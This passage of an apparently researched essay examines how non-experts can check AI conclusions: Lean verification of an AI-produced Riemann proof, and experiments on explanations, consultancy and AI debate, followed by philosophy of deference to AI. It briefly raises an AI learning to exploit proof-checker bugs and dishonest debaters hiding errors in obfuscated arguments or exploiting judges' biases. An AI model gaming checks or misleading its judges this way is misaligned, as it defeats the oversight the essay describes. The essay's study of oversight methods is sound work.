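No kernel can test whether a formal statement expresses the intended claim, and it is easy to get this wrong. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* gives the example of a relative of the zeta function that Mathlib defines as an infinite sum. Where the sum has no value, Lean returns 0 by convention. A careless version of the hypothesis would count those points as zeros of the function, although the 0 is only Lean's default value. The risk is small for the Riemann hypothesis itself. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the formal statement in *Formalizing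 zeta and L-functions in Lean* well over a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have tailored the statement to fit the proof. A reader needs only two of the 175,187 files to inspect the claim, as pengowray points out in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*.

The axioms also matter, because anyone can "prove" a theorem by assuming it. Sutherland found that the Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which ordinary mathematics in Lean routinely uses. One lets mathematicians treat two statements as equal if each implies the other. A later extension of the proof by the company Axiom Math is less secure. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the extension adds three axioms that are supposed to express published theorems, and that people still need to confirm that they do.

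Kernels can have bugs, and so can the software around them. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a flaw that made Lean mark a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof, so a successful compile was not enough to show that the proof was correct. An AI system trained to produce proofs that Lean accepts might learn to exploit such flaws.

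This is why it matters that Lean can export a proof for other programs to check, a feature that its creator, de Moura (2025), presents as a reason not to have to trust Lean's own checker. Programmers have written kernels in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. They could still share a flaw in Lean's logic. Two of the checkers therefore come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as set theory is sound. (Somebody or something had to check that proof too, of course.)

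A faulty memory chip might corrupt one run, but hardware faults are very unlikely to make different programs accept the same false proof on computers in Massachusetts, Ontario and elsewhere. The remaining doubt is probably smaller than the doubt about many long proofs that experts have read and approved.

### Proof or testimony

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. They used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to go through more cases than anyone could check by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether mathematicians know such a result by proof or by trusting a computer.

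Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon whose results always hold up when people can check them. Eventually Simon announces theorems whose proofs nobody can follow, and mathematicians start to write "Simon says" in place of proofs. Tymoczko thought "by computer" works in much the same way, although the evidence that computers are reliable is far better. He concluded that the four-colour theorem rests partly on an experiment, and that accepting it as proved changes what "proof" means.

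The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that the computer changes only how people check a proof. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on whether anyone can take it in. This seems right about proofs, but Tymoczko was also asking what justifies people in believing the theorem, and he has a point about that. Rubinstein ran some programs and read the results, which is why he believes the Riemann proof is valid. Someone who has only heard about this depends on testimony.

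Mathematicians depended on testimony long before they used computers. In Vice's 2019 article *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*, Buzzard says he believes that nobody, alive or dead, knows every detail of the original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that mathematicians accept it because the "elders" of the field do. The testimony about the Riemann proof is better because it reports only that a program finished without an error, and any doubter with the right equipment can reproduce that result, which they can't do with an elder's judgement.

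It also differs from the Simon case, where mathematicians who accept "Simon says" are relying on Simon's track record. The proof would be just as good even if Claude had a terrible record.

Hardwig wanted every chain of trust to end with a person who has the evidence. Here it ends with a procedure that many people have carried out, though perhaps none of them could explain why the theorem is true. That is a loss for mathematicians, who usually want to learn something from a proof, but a much smaller one for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true. Buzzard compiled the Fermat proof himself and, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from it.

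### What experts added to the Yang–Mills proof

In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts assessed the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the result but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

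Even if a kernel has approved every step of a proof, acceptance by a committee of experts is valuable, mainly because they can judge whether the formal statement captures the intended problem. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed for over a century about what it means. But stating that a quantum theory "exists" requires a list of the conditions that a mathematical object must satisfy to count as that theory. A kernel can confirm that an object satisfies those conditions, but only people who know the physics can judge whether they are the right ones. The experts could also decide who deserved credit, which proof checkers don't assess.

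OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows why the exact statement being proved matters. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* describes the company's proof as logically flawless, thanks to the proof checker Lean, while mathematicians still argue about whether it answers the original question. A non-expert can't settle that argument by running Lean again. She has to rely on experts to interpret the statement, but not to check the thousands of steps in the proof.

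### Which advice has a cheap check

Lean can't check the patient's diagnosis, because no axioms imply that a particular shadow is a scar. A biopsy is her closest equivalent to checking an answer by multiplying 83 by 97. If it finds cancer cells, she has a tumour, whatever reasoning led the AI system to call the shadow a scar. But putting a needle into a lung carries some risk, and a sample without cancer cells doesn't prove that the shadow is harmless, since the needle may have missed the tumour.

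An old scan would be a simpler test. If one from several years ago shows the same shadow at the same size, a tumour is much less likely. Somebody still has to compare the two images, but that is easier than diagnosing from one. Neither test can show whether the operation would be worth the risk to her.

Legal advice often contains parts that are easy to check. Anyone can look up whether a case exists and whether the ruling contains the words a chatbot quotes from it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They could have discovered this by searching a legal database for a few minutes. It takes more skill to tell whether a real case supports the argument. A client who follows advice to settle out of court may never be able to test it properly, because they won't find out what the jury would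 have decided.

In public policy, computers can check whether software follows the rules. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, mentions that French researchers have used formal verification to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits. Somebody first has to translate the law into formal rules, so people again have to check that the formal statement is the right one. Even if the software pays every family what the law prescribes, the law itself may be bad. Finding out whether a benefit reduces child poverty might take a trial lasting years, and the result might not hold in another country.

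A report can seem more trustworthy than it is when the parts that are easy to check are all correct. For example, a client can confirm that every case a legal chatbot cites is real, but the chatbot's advice may depend mostly on a judgement about how a court will see those cases. Before acting on the advice, the client can do little to assess that judgement except weigh the arguments for and against it.

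## Whether non-experts can judge explanations and opposing arguments

When there is no easy way to check a conclusion, a non-expert can still ask for reasons. The patient could ask the AI system to explain why it identified the shadow as a scar, or ask for the strongest argument on each side and decide which is better. Either way, she has to evaluate some of the reasoning herself, in a field she doesn't know. Researchers have tested how well people do this, usually by giving them hard questions with known answers and an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong.

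### How explanations raise confidence

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that step-by-step reasoning makes an AI system seem worth deferring to. Text in which a model makes an assumption, reconsiders the evidence and revises its conclusion reads like a record of careful thought, whether or not it is one. To defer, readers must also believe that the system knows more than they do, since few people would let a random stranger calculate a drug dose just because the stranger can think. Headlines about machines beating doctors encourage that belief. The paper reports no experiment of its own, but other researchers have tested parts of its argument.

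Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, which was only 50% to 63% on the exam and trivia questions used. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Models also assign each answer a probability that users normally don't see. When the researchers reworded the explanations to sound unsure whenever this probability was low, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

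An explanation's tone can help non-experts if someone has matched it to the model's chances of being right. Otherwise, a confident tone may only discourage them from looking for mistakes. In an experiment with 800 people for *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues inserted omissions, contradictions and invented details into models' reasoning about moral scenarios. People tended to trust the reasoning if they agreed with its conclusion, even when it was flawed, and they scrutinised it less when it sounded confident.

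Seeing an AI's reasoning can also make people rely less on their own knowledge. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which people had relevant information about personality fit that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw only its recommendation, 81.3% when they also saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when the reasoning was extensive. The effect is small, and the length of the reasoning made no difference, unlike in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

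A useful explanation would make people accept more answers when the AI is right and fewer when it is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight of the AI's answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation.

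| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. But their figures suggest that the full reasoning helped too, since it led people to accept many more correct answers and only slightly more wrong ones. With about 200 judgements per group, chance alone could explain a gap of six or seven points. It is clearer that no group did well, since even the best were right only 60% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%.

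Other evidence suggests that seeing both sides helps when the AI is wrong. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal online content had to pick the legal provision that applied. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they did better with "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against the options, than with a conventional explanation of the suggestion. They also did much better when the wrong suggestion was completely off the subject than when it was a near miss. Similarly, a patient would notice if a report on her lung described a broken wrist, but might not notice if it called a tumour a scar.

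Seeing both sides may also make people less confident in correct judgements. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier study of fact-checking, found that people who saw explanations for both verdicts were less confident than people who saw retrieved evidence, whether they were right or wrong. Both groups were still too confident in their wrong judgements.

### Questioning the adviser and looking things up

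In most of these experiments, people could only read what the AI had written. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to question an AI or research its claims.

In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language with few speakers. Before they had any help, they were right 55% of the time. The participants then questioned an OpenAI model that they knew was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right. The instructions suggested tactics, such as asking for specific facts before asking for the answer.

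People who questioned the model were right 69% of the time, significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting its direct answers. Others, who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, scored 73%, not significantly different from the model alone. The arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. In an exploratory analysis, this group was more accurate when the model was wrong, but that was only a quarter of the cases, and there was no significant benefit overall. Their Brier scores were also worse, meaning the probabilities they gave were less accurate.

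Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which a person reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model simply argued for the right answer in the conversation. In 40, the person got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by combining its replies, or did both. A person can notice a contradiction without knowing any law or surgery, so checking for contradictions is one of the few tests that a complete novice can use. A contradiction can show that an adviser is unreliable on a question, but not which answer is right.

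People had much more time in the main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using other AI systems. Half of them also received a list of research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, so neither group did better than if they had accepted every answer.

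Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One participant who found nothing to dispute a wrong answer wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct".

This is a reasonable way to think, up to a point. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose 30% of wrong answers without casting doubt on any right ones. Someone who finds no problem should then become 81% confident. But confidence should drop to zero for the wrong answers that the research exposes, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 57%. Since people's average confidence in wrong answers rose, they were probably relying too much on their research. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour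 information that supports what one already believes. People may have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's answer, even a part that was not in dispute. Alternatively, some people may have trusted GPT-4 too little to begin with.

For the problems GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought that only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Better guidance might have helped, and Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods. The models were also old. A newer model would be right more often, so people would have fewer mistakes to find, and it would be harder for them to do better than someone who accepts every answer.

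### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

These results contrast with an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the model alone or people without it. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, and Bowman's team thought these tactics had helped.

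Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. They did best when they sent none. This suggests a simpler explanation of the gains, which is that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time, both overall and on the questions she can't answer. If she answers the questions she knows and accepts the model's answers to the rest, she scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 79%. She does better than the model without judging any of its arguments. Her advantage shrinks as models improve, and it disappears once the model correctly answers every question she can.

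The reanalysis does not prove that this happened. People may have sent more messages about harder questions, in which case long conversations would be a sign of difficulty and not a cause of mistakes. Bowman's team also asked questions about stories that were too long to read in the time allowed, and for those questions the number of messages made no significant difference. The simple strategy is still sensible for a patient. She should correct the system if it has her medical history wrong, but she has little reason to trust her own opinion about the density of the shadow.

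### Why a false claim might be easier to attack than to defend

In a setup researchers call consultancy, one AI, the consultant, argues for an answer and a judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. In experiments with human consultants, judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which is hard for a judge to ask for without knowing what it is.

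In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The three researchers hoped lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

An argument for a false conclusion must contain a false premise or a bad inference. If it has 20 steps, the judge may not be able to check them all, but a knowledgeable opponent can find the worst one, and then the judge has to check only that step. For example, if one AI claims that 8,051 is prime, its opponent can point to the factors 83 and 97, and the judge can multiply them. An opponent couldn't do this if the claim were about 8,053, which is prime.

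Finding a fault may also take less ability than producing an answer. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 15.7% of questions right, but a much stronger model agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts when it criticised answers. (This would be less impressive if nearly all the answers it criticised were right, or nearly all were wrong, since a critic could then score well by always giving the same verdict.)

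Debate is less useful if the judge can't check the disputed step. If one AI tells the patient that ragged edges are a strong sign of cancer and the other denies it, they have narrowed the disagreement to a point she still can't settle. A dishonest AI might also make its argument so complicated that its opponent can't find the mistake, which researchers call the problem of obfuscated arguments. Sometimes the truth also takes longer to explain than the falsehood. And AIs trained to win debates may learn to exploit judges' prejudices.

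*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AIs work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify, instead of competing to persuade. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also relies on checks, and allows for people making mistakes when they apply them. Its analysis depends on how often they do so and how often a check passes a false claim. If a false claim had a 40% chance of surviving each check, for whatever reason, it would have only a 1% chance of surviving five independent ones. But the freelancers who spent 20 minutes on each question show that people can work hard at checking and still miss most errors.

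### Debate experiments before 2025

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments, which had mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading comprehension questions. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and found that debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive improved judges' accuracy in similar tests. But a more capable consultant made judges less accurate, because they agreed with it more often whether it was right or wrong.

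Debate's advantage was smaller and less consistent when the judge could see everything the debaters could. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who used AI judges, found in 2024 that debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, infer that some of the earlier gains came from bringing evidence to the judge's attention. That would help the patient less, because she couldn't read her scan even if the hospital gave it to her today.

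Most of these experiments also made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. This is a good test of whether an AI can mislead people, but a useful adviser is right much more often than that. In open consultancy, the AI instead argues for its own answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public experiment with human judges and a leading AI model in which any other method had outperformed open consultancy.

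### What an accuracy of 57.6% is worth

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. They wrote pairs of statements about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded research into them and gave up. People chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

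Before the debate, 38 of 92 people (41.3%) chose the true statement, and afterwards 53 did (57.6%). Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. In the consultancy experiment, 80 people questioned a single AI that argued for an assigned statement. Their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after), but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate raised confidence by less, from 58 to 68.

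Guessing at random between two statements would give 50% accuracy. People started below that because the false statements were deliberately plausible and about half the sample had a mistaken belief about the wider topic. More than half of the improvement therefore only brought them up to chance. For a group of 92, the 95% confidence interval around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes 50%. The experiment is good evidence that debate improved people's answers, but not that it made them better than chance.

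Suppose people really are right 57.6% of the time after a debate, whichever statement is true. A person's verdict then multiplies the odds of the statement she picks by 57.6/42.4, or about 1.36. If the hospital's system is right 95% of the time and calls the shadow a scar, the odds of a scar are 19 to 1. If the patient then reads a debate and finds the case for a tumour more convincing, the odds of a scar only fall to about 14 to 1, so she should still expect a scar. If she instead had two equally good advisers who disagreed, even this weak evidence would help her choose between them.

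A non-expert's confidence in her judgement would also give her some evidence of whether it is right. Carro and colleagues pooled the judgements people made after reading debates and found that 61.3% were right. Among the 28% of judgements made with a reported confidence of at least 85, three quarters were right.

The best results came from combining several people's judgements. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. When they gave more weight to confident votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With votes weighted equally, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. These groups never met. Other participants did discuss a debate together, but this did not make them more accurate.

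If three people are each right 57.6% of the time and err independently, their majority vote will be right about 61% of the time. Reaching 95% would take more than 100 such people, and even that estimate is optimistic, because a misleading debate would tend to mislead many of its readers at once.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges, which started with much more knowledge of the topics than people had. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Both remained far more accurate than the human judges. A non-expert might therefore get a better verdict by having a third AI judge the debate, but she would then need a reason to trust that AI.

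### People who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject people felt strongly about. Few of Carro's participants probably felt that way about supersonic aircraft. In the COVID-19 study, 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics judged whether specific claims about it were true. GPT-4o played either two debaters or a single consultant, and the consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

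Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate helped both people with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven points, but consultancy made people with mainstream views less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the advantage for sceptics was not statistically significant. The published version of the study adds claims about climate change, and Rahman and colleagues put debate's overall advantage across the two subjects at 4 to 10 points.

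A single adviser often changed people's minds, even when it was wrong. The consultant won over people who had the wrong answer 75% of the time when it argued for the right one, and 51% of people who had the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued against it. People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. After consultancy, their Brier score was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every claim a 50% chance. After debate, it was 0.231.

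Based on these figures, people would be right about 82% of the time with a consultant that was right 95% of the time, if they reacted to it in the same way. That is better than the 70% they achieved after debates, but much worse than the 95% they would get by always accepting its answer. On the same assumption, consultancy would beat debate if the consultant were right more than about 70% of the time. This estimate is rough, because people would probably react differently if they knew the consultant had such a good record. But it suggests that debate's advantage in these experiments depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong.

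### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate works. One AI model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike the debaters in the other experiments, neither the solver nor the critic had to defend a position it thought was false.

Adding the critic made the judge more accurate in three of the five combinations of models tested and made no difference in the other two. In those three, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more correct ones. The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. For example, if a critic said a program would fail on a particular input, the judge could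 work out what the program did with that input. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, as the researchers acknowledge, and people may not behave like AI judges.

If human judges need the same two conditions, the patient can easily meet the first, because almost any good medical AI will be better than she is at telling a tumour from a scar. The second is harder to meet, because she can check very few of the AI's claims. Suppose a critic objects that the hospital's system ignored an earlier scan on which the shadow was smaller. She can ask the hospital whether such a scan exists and have somebody compare the two. But if the critic objects that scars rarely have edges like these, she can only judge the objection by how convincing it sounds, and people in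 these experiments were not good at that.

She therefore gains more from asking for one specific objection and a way to test it than from reading a long debate. If the objection passes the test, she has a good reason to delay the decision or ask for a biopsy. If she can't test it, she shouldn't let it outweigh the record of a system that is right about 95 scans in 100.

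## Whether to adopt the AI's conclusion or weigh it

Even if the patient can't judge an objection to the AI system's verdict, she may know something else relevant to whether the verdict is right. Suppose she has good evidence that when the hospital's system classifies a shadow like hers as a scar, it is right nine times out of ten. Suppose also that surgeons abroad removed a cancer from her kidney eight years ago. The hospital has no record of this, and the system received only her scan. She could adopt the system's conclusion and disregard the old cancer, or she could weigh both as evidence. Philosophers argued about this choice before AI systems gave diagnoses, because people face it whenever they consult someone who knows more than they do.

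### Whether an AI system can be an authority

A source that deserves special weight is usually called an epistemic authority. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, defines this roughly as someone with a substantial advantage in a field who is therefore able, and also prepared, to help another person reach the truth or some other intellectual goal. The other person must also correctly believe this. Authority therefore depends on who is asking. A grandmother who knows little about fish can still be her grandchild's authority on how fish breathe. But if one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, Jäger would not normally call the first an authority for the second.

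The scan system has a large advantage over the patient. The standard objection to calling it an authority is that authorities must know or understand their subject, which requires beliefs, and AI systems probably have none. According to Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, the philosopher Rico Hauswald answers this objection to language models by changing the definition of authority, rather than by denying that they are authorities or granting that they have beliefs. In his account, someone defers to a model by treating its output as a strong enough sign of the truth to believe what it suggests. The output has to be reliably related to the truth, but the model doesn't have to believe anything.

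Mizrahi replies that language models don't deserve this status if they are "bullshit machines", which produce text without regard for its truth, or if nobody can hold them accountable for that text. The first objection is a good reason not to believe a model merely because it writes well, but people sensibly believe thermometer readings even though a thermometer has no regard for truth either. The second objection, like Koskinen's argument about trust, doesn't show how likely the diagnosis is to be right.

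Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems cannot be experts because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. According to a University of Zurich summary (IBME, *New Publication*), they allow AI only a weak authority in certain contexts. They think that a person who makes an AI system part of their own thinking can form a hybrid with it that is both an expert and an authority. This might describe a radiologist who has worked with the system for years. It doesn't help the patient whose specialist and AI system disagree, because she has no single hybrid to defer to.

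Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that something can be both an expert and a scientific instrument. Bell (2026) doubts in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that revising such concepts achieves much. He would treat an AI system as if it were a human adviser when the comparison helps answer a practical question, without claiming that it is one. This seems sensible, since a patient who learns that the system counts as an authority still has to decide what to do with its conclusion.

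### Trusting and relying

The comparison with a human adviser is weakest when it comes to trust, since, as Koskinen argued, people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. If the specialist recommended an operation because she wanted the fee, she would betray the patient's trust. If the AI system mistakes a tumour for a scar, it disappoints the patient, as a ladder does when it breaks, but it does not betray her. (The company that sold the system could betray her, for example by hiding its failures.)

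The philosopher Arnon Keren argues that trusting a speaker involves setting one's own reasons aside, because trust means lowering one's guard, and someone who keeps weighing her own reasons is still guarding against a false belief. Jäger replies that this doesn't show when it is rational to lower one's guard, and that people can lower it partly. Keren's argument has even less force for an AI system, because a patient can rely on the system and still take precautions without wronging it, just as a climber can rely on one rope and attach a second.

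The patient also came to rely on the system because of evidence about its past results. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) examines a tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority. If she believes the system because it is right nine times out of ten, she already seems to be treating its verdict as evidence. So if she should ignore everything else she knows, it must be because doing so would make her more accurate.

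### The case for setting one's own reasons aside

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a view called preemption, adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. On this view, the fact that an authority believes something should replace a person's other reasons for or against believing it. Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* explains the view using Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. She may know that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but she doesn't weigh these facts when deciding whether to stop. In the same way, the patient would remember her kidney cancer but not use it to form a belief about the shadow.

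Raz and Zagzebski argue that people who mix their own judgement with a better judge's are less accurate than if they simply adopted the better judge's. Suppose the patient would guess correctly on 60 of 100 shadows, the system would be right on 90, and their mistakes are independent. They would disagree on 42 shadows, and the system would be right on 36 of those. If she went with her own guess in a quarter of these disagreements, chosen at random, she would on average lose nine correct answers and gain 1.5. Her accuracy would be 82.5%, much better than guessing alone but worse than always adopting the system's answer.

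Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. People tend to predict green about 75% of the time, which makes them right on only 62.5% of flashes if their guesses don't track the actual sequence. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time.

### What the argument leaves out

Raz's version of the argument assumes that "there is no other relevant information available". The patient's guesses about density and edges add no relevant information, because she bases them on the same scan the system uses and reads it badly. Her previous cancer is other relevant information, so the argument gives her good reason to ignore her impressions of the scan but not her medical history.

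Lackey adds that someone could always follow an authority without replacing her own reasons, by giving the authority's verdict enough weight to outweigh them every time. She would be right as often as someone who did replace her reasons, and she could do better by following the authority except when she knows it is wrong. That is true, but people can't always tell whether they know it is wrong. On a question with two possible answers, overruling a source improves accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the cases in which she overrules it. The experiments with debate and consultancy showed that people's confidence can be a poor guide to whether they are right.

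Preemption also makes it hard to recognise an absurd claim. Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, and accepts that the patient could then stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey points out that the patient finds the order absurd only because of other things she knows about pills, which she was supposed to set aside. A similar problem arises when two authorities disagree, as the patient's do. If each verdict replaces all her other reasons, she has no reasons left for choosing between them.

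Lackey's most serious worry is about people who grow up among white supremacists or in a cult. They may sincerely judge that their leaders are the best guides to the truth, and under preemption they should then ignore any evidence that the leaders are wrong. Jäger replies that such leaders are not authorities under a definition that requires a real advantage. This answers the objection to the definition, but as Jäger admits, it doesn't help people who have already picked the wrong authority. Someone who has chosen an unreliable chatbot would be in the same position.

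Jäger's own objection concerns understanding. A good teacher wants pupils to see which of their reasons were good and where they went wrong, rather than drop their reasons and adopt her conclusion. This matters for a trainee radiologist who learns from an AI system. The patient has to decide by Friday and mainly wants to know whether she has a tumour, so she loses little by adopting the AI's conclusion without understanding the reasons for it.

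### Experts as advisers

Lackey concludes that people should always treat experts as advisers and weigh their testimony as evidence, as jurors do when each side calls its own expert. An adviser should also be able to answer questions. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying solely on a competent colleague's word. The oncologist may know that the diagnosis is true, but she can't answer if the patient asks how anyone can tell. A doctor who merely passes on an AI system's diagnosis would be in much the same position.

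Lackey says that even people who can't tell which expert is more reliable can tell who explains things clearly, listens well and takes their concerns seriously. The drawback of applying this model to chatbots is that they can appear to do all this whether or not their answers are right. In Steyvers's experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but were no more accurate. Lackey also requires advisers to be reliable, and with AI that requirement has to count for more than the others.

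### Whether opacity makes deference more dangerous

Benjamin Lange argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that the objections to preemption are stronger for AI than for human authorities. Because AI systems are opaque and have impressive records, users may assume that a system has already taken their own reasons into account. They may also miss its errors, since it doesn't show the hesitation or doubt that a person might. And a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained verdict gains no new ones, so she comes to depend on the system without understanding the case any better.

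The first danger is real, but in one respect it is easier to avoid with an AI that reads scans than with a human expert. The hospital knows exactly what input the network received, even if nobody knows how it reached its verdict. If the only input was a scan, the verdict can't have taken into account a kidney operation that left no trace on the scan. It is harder to be sure what a specialist noticed or remembered from the patient's file.

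Lange's second point is too sweeping. Many systems report probabilities, and language models sometimes contradict themselves in ways a novice can notice. But these signals help only if they match how often the system is wrong, and users can't assume that they do. The third point applies mainly to doctors, because the patient had few reasons of her own for reading the scan one way or another, and so had little to lose.

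### When to withhold deference

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, in which an authority's verdict counts as one weighty reason among others. People should defer to a system with a proven advantage by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

1. The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
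3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange thinks few current systems qualify for default deference. Developers would have to show sustained accuracy, keep checking it, and give users a way to detect these four situations. Narrow medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical tests come closest. The four situations also support Lange's case for human oversight, since somebody has to notice when one arises.

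In practice, this is closer to preemption than it sounds. Under Lange's rule, the user adopts the system's conclusion unless one of the four situations arises. If one does, she should withhold or revisit her deference, but the rule doesn't specify how far she should change her mind. The third situation shows the difficulty. A specialist who is somewhat less reliable than the system may not count as "comparably reliable", but her disagreement is still evidence of a tumour. It would be odd to give that evidence no weight until her accuracy reached some threshold.

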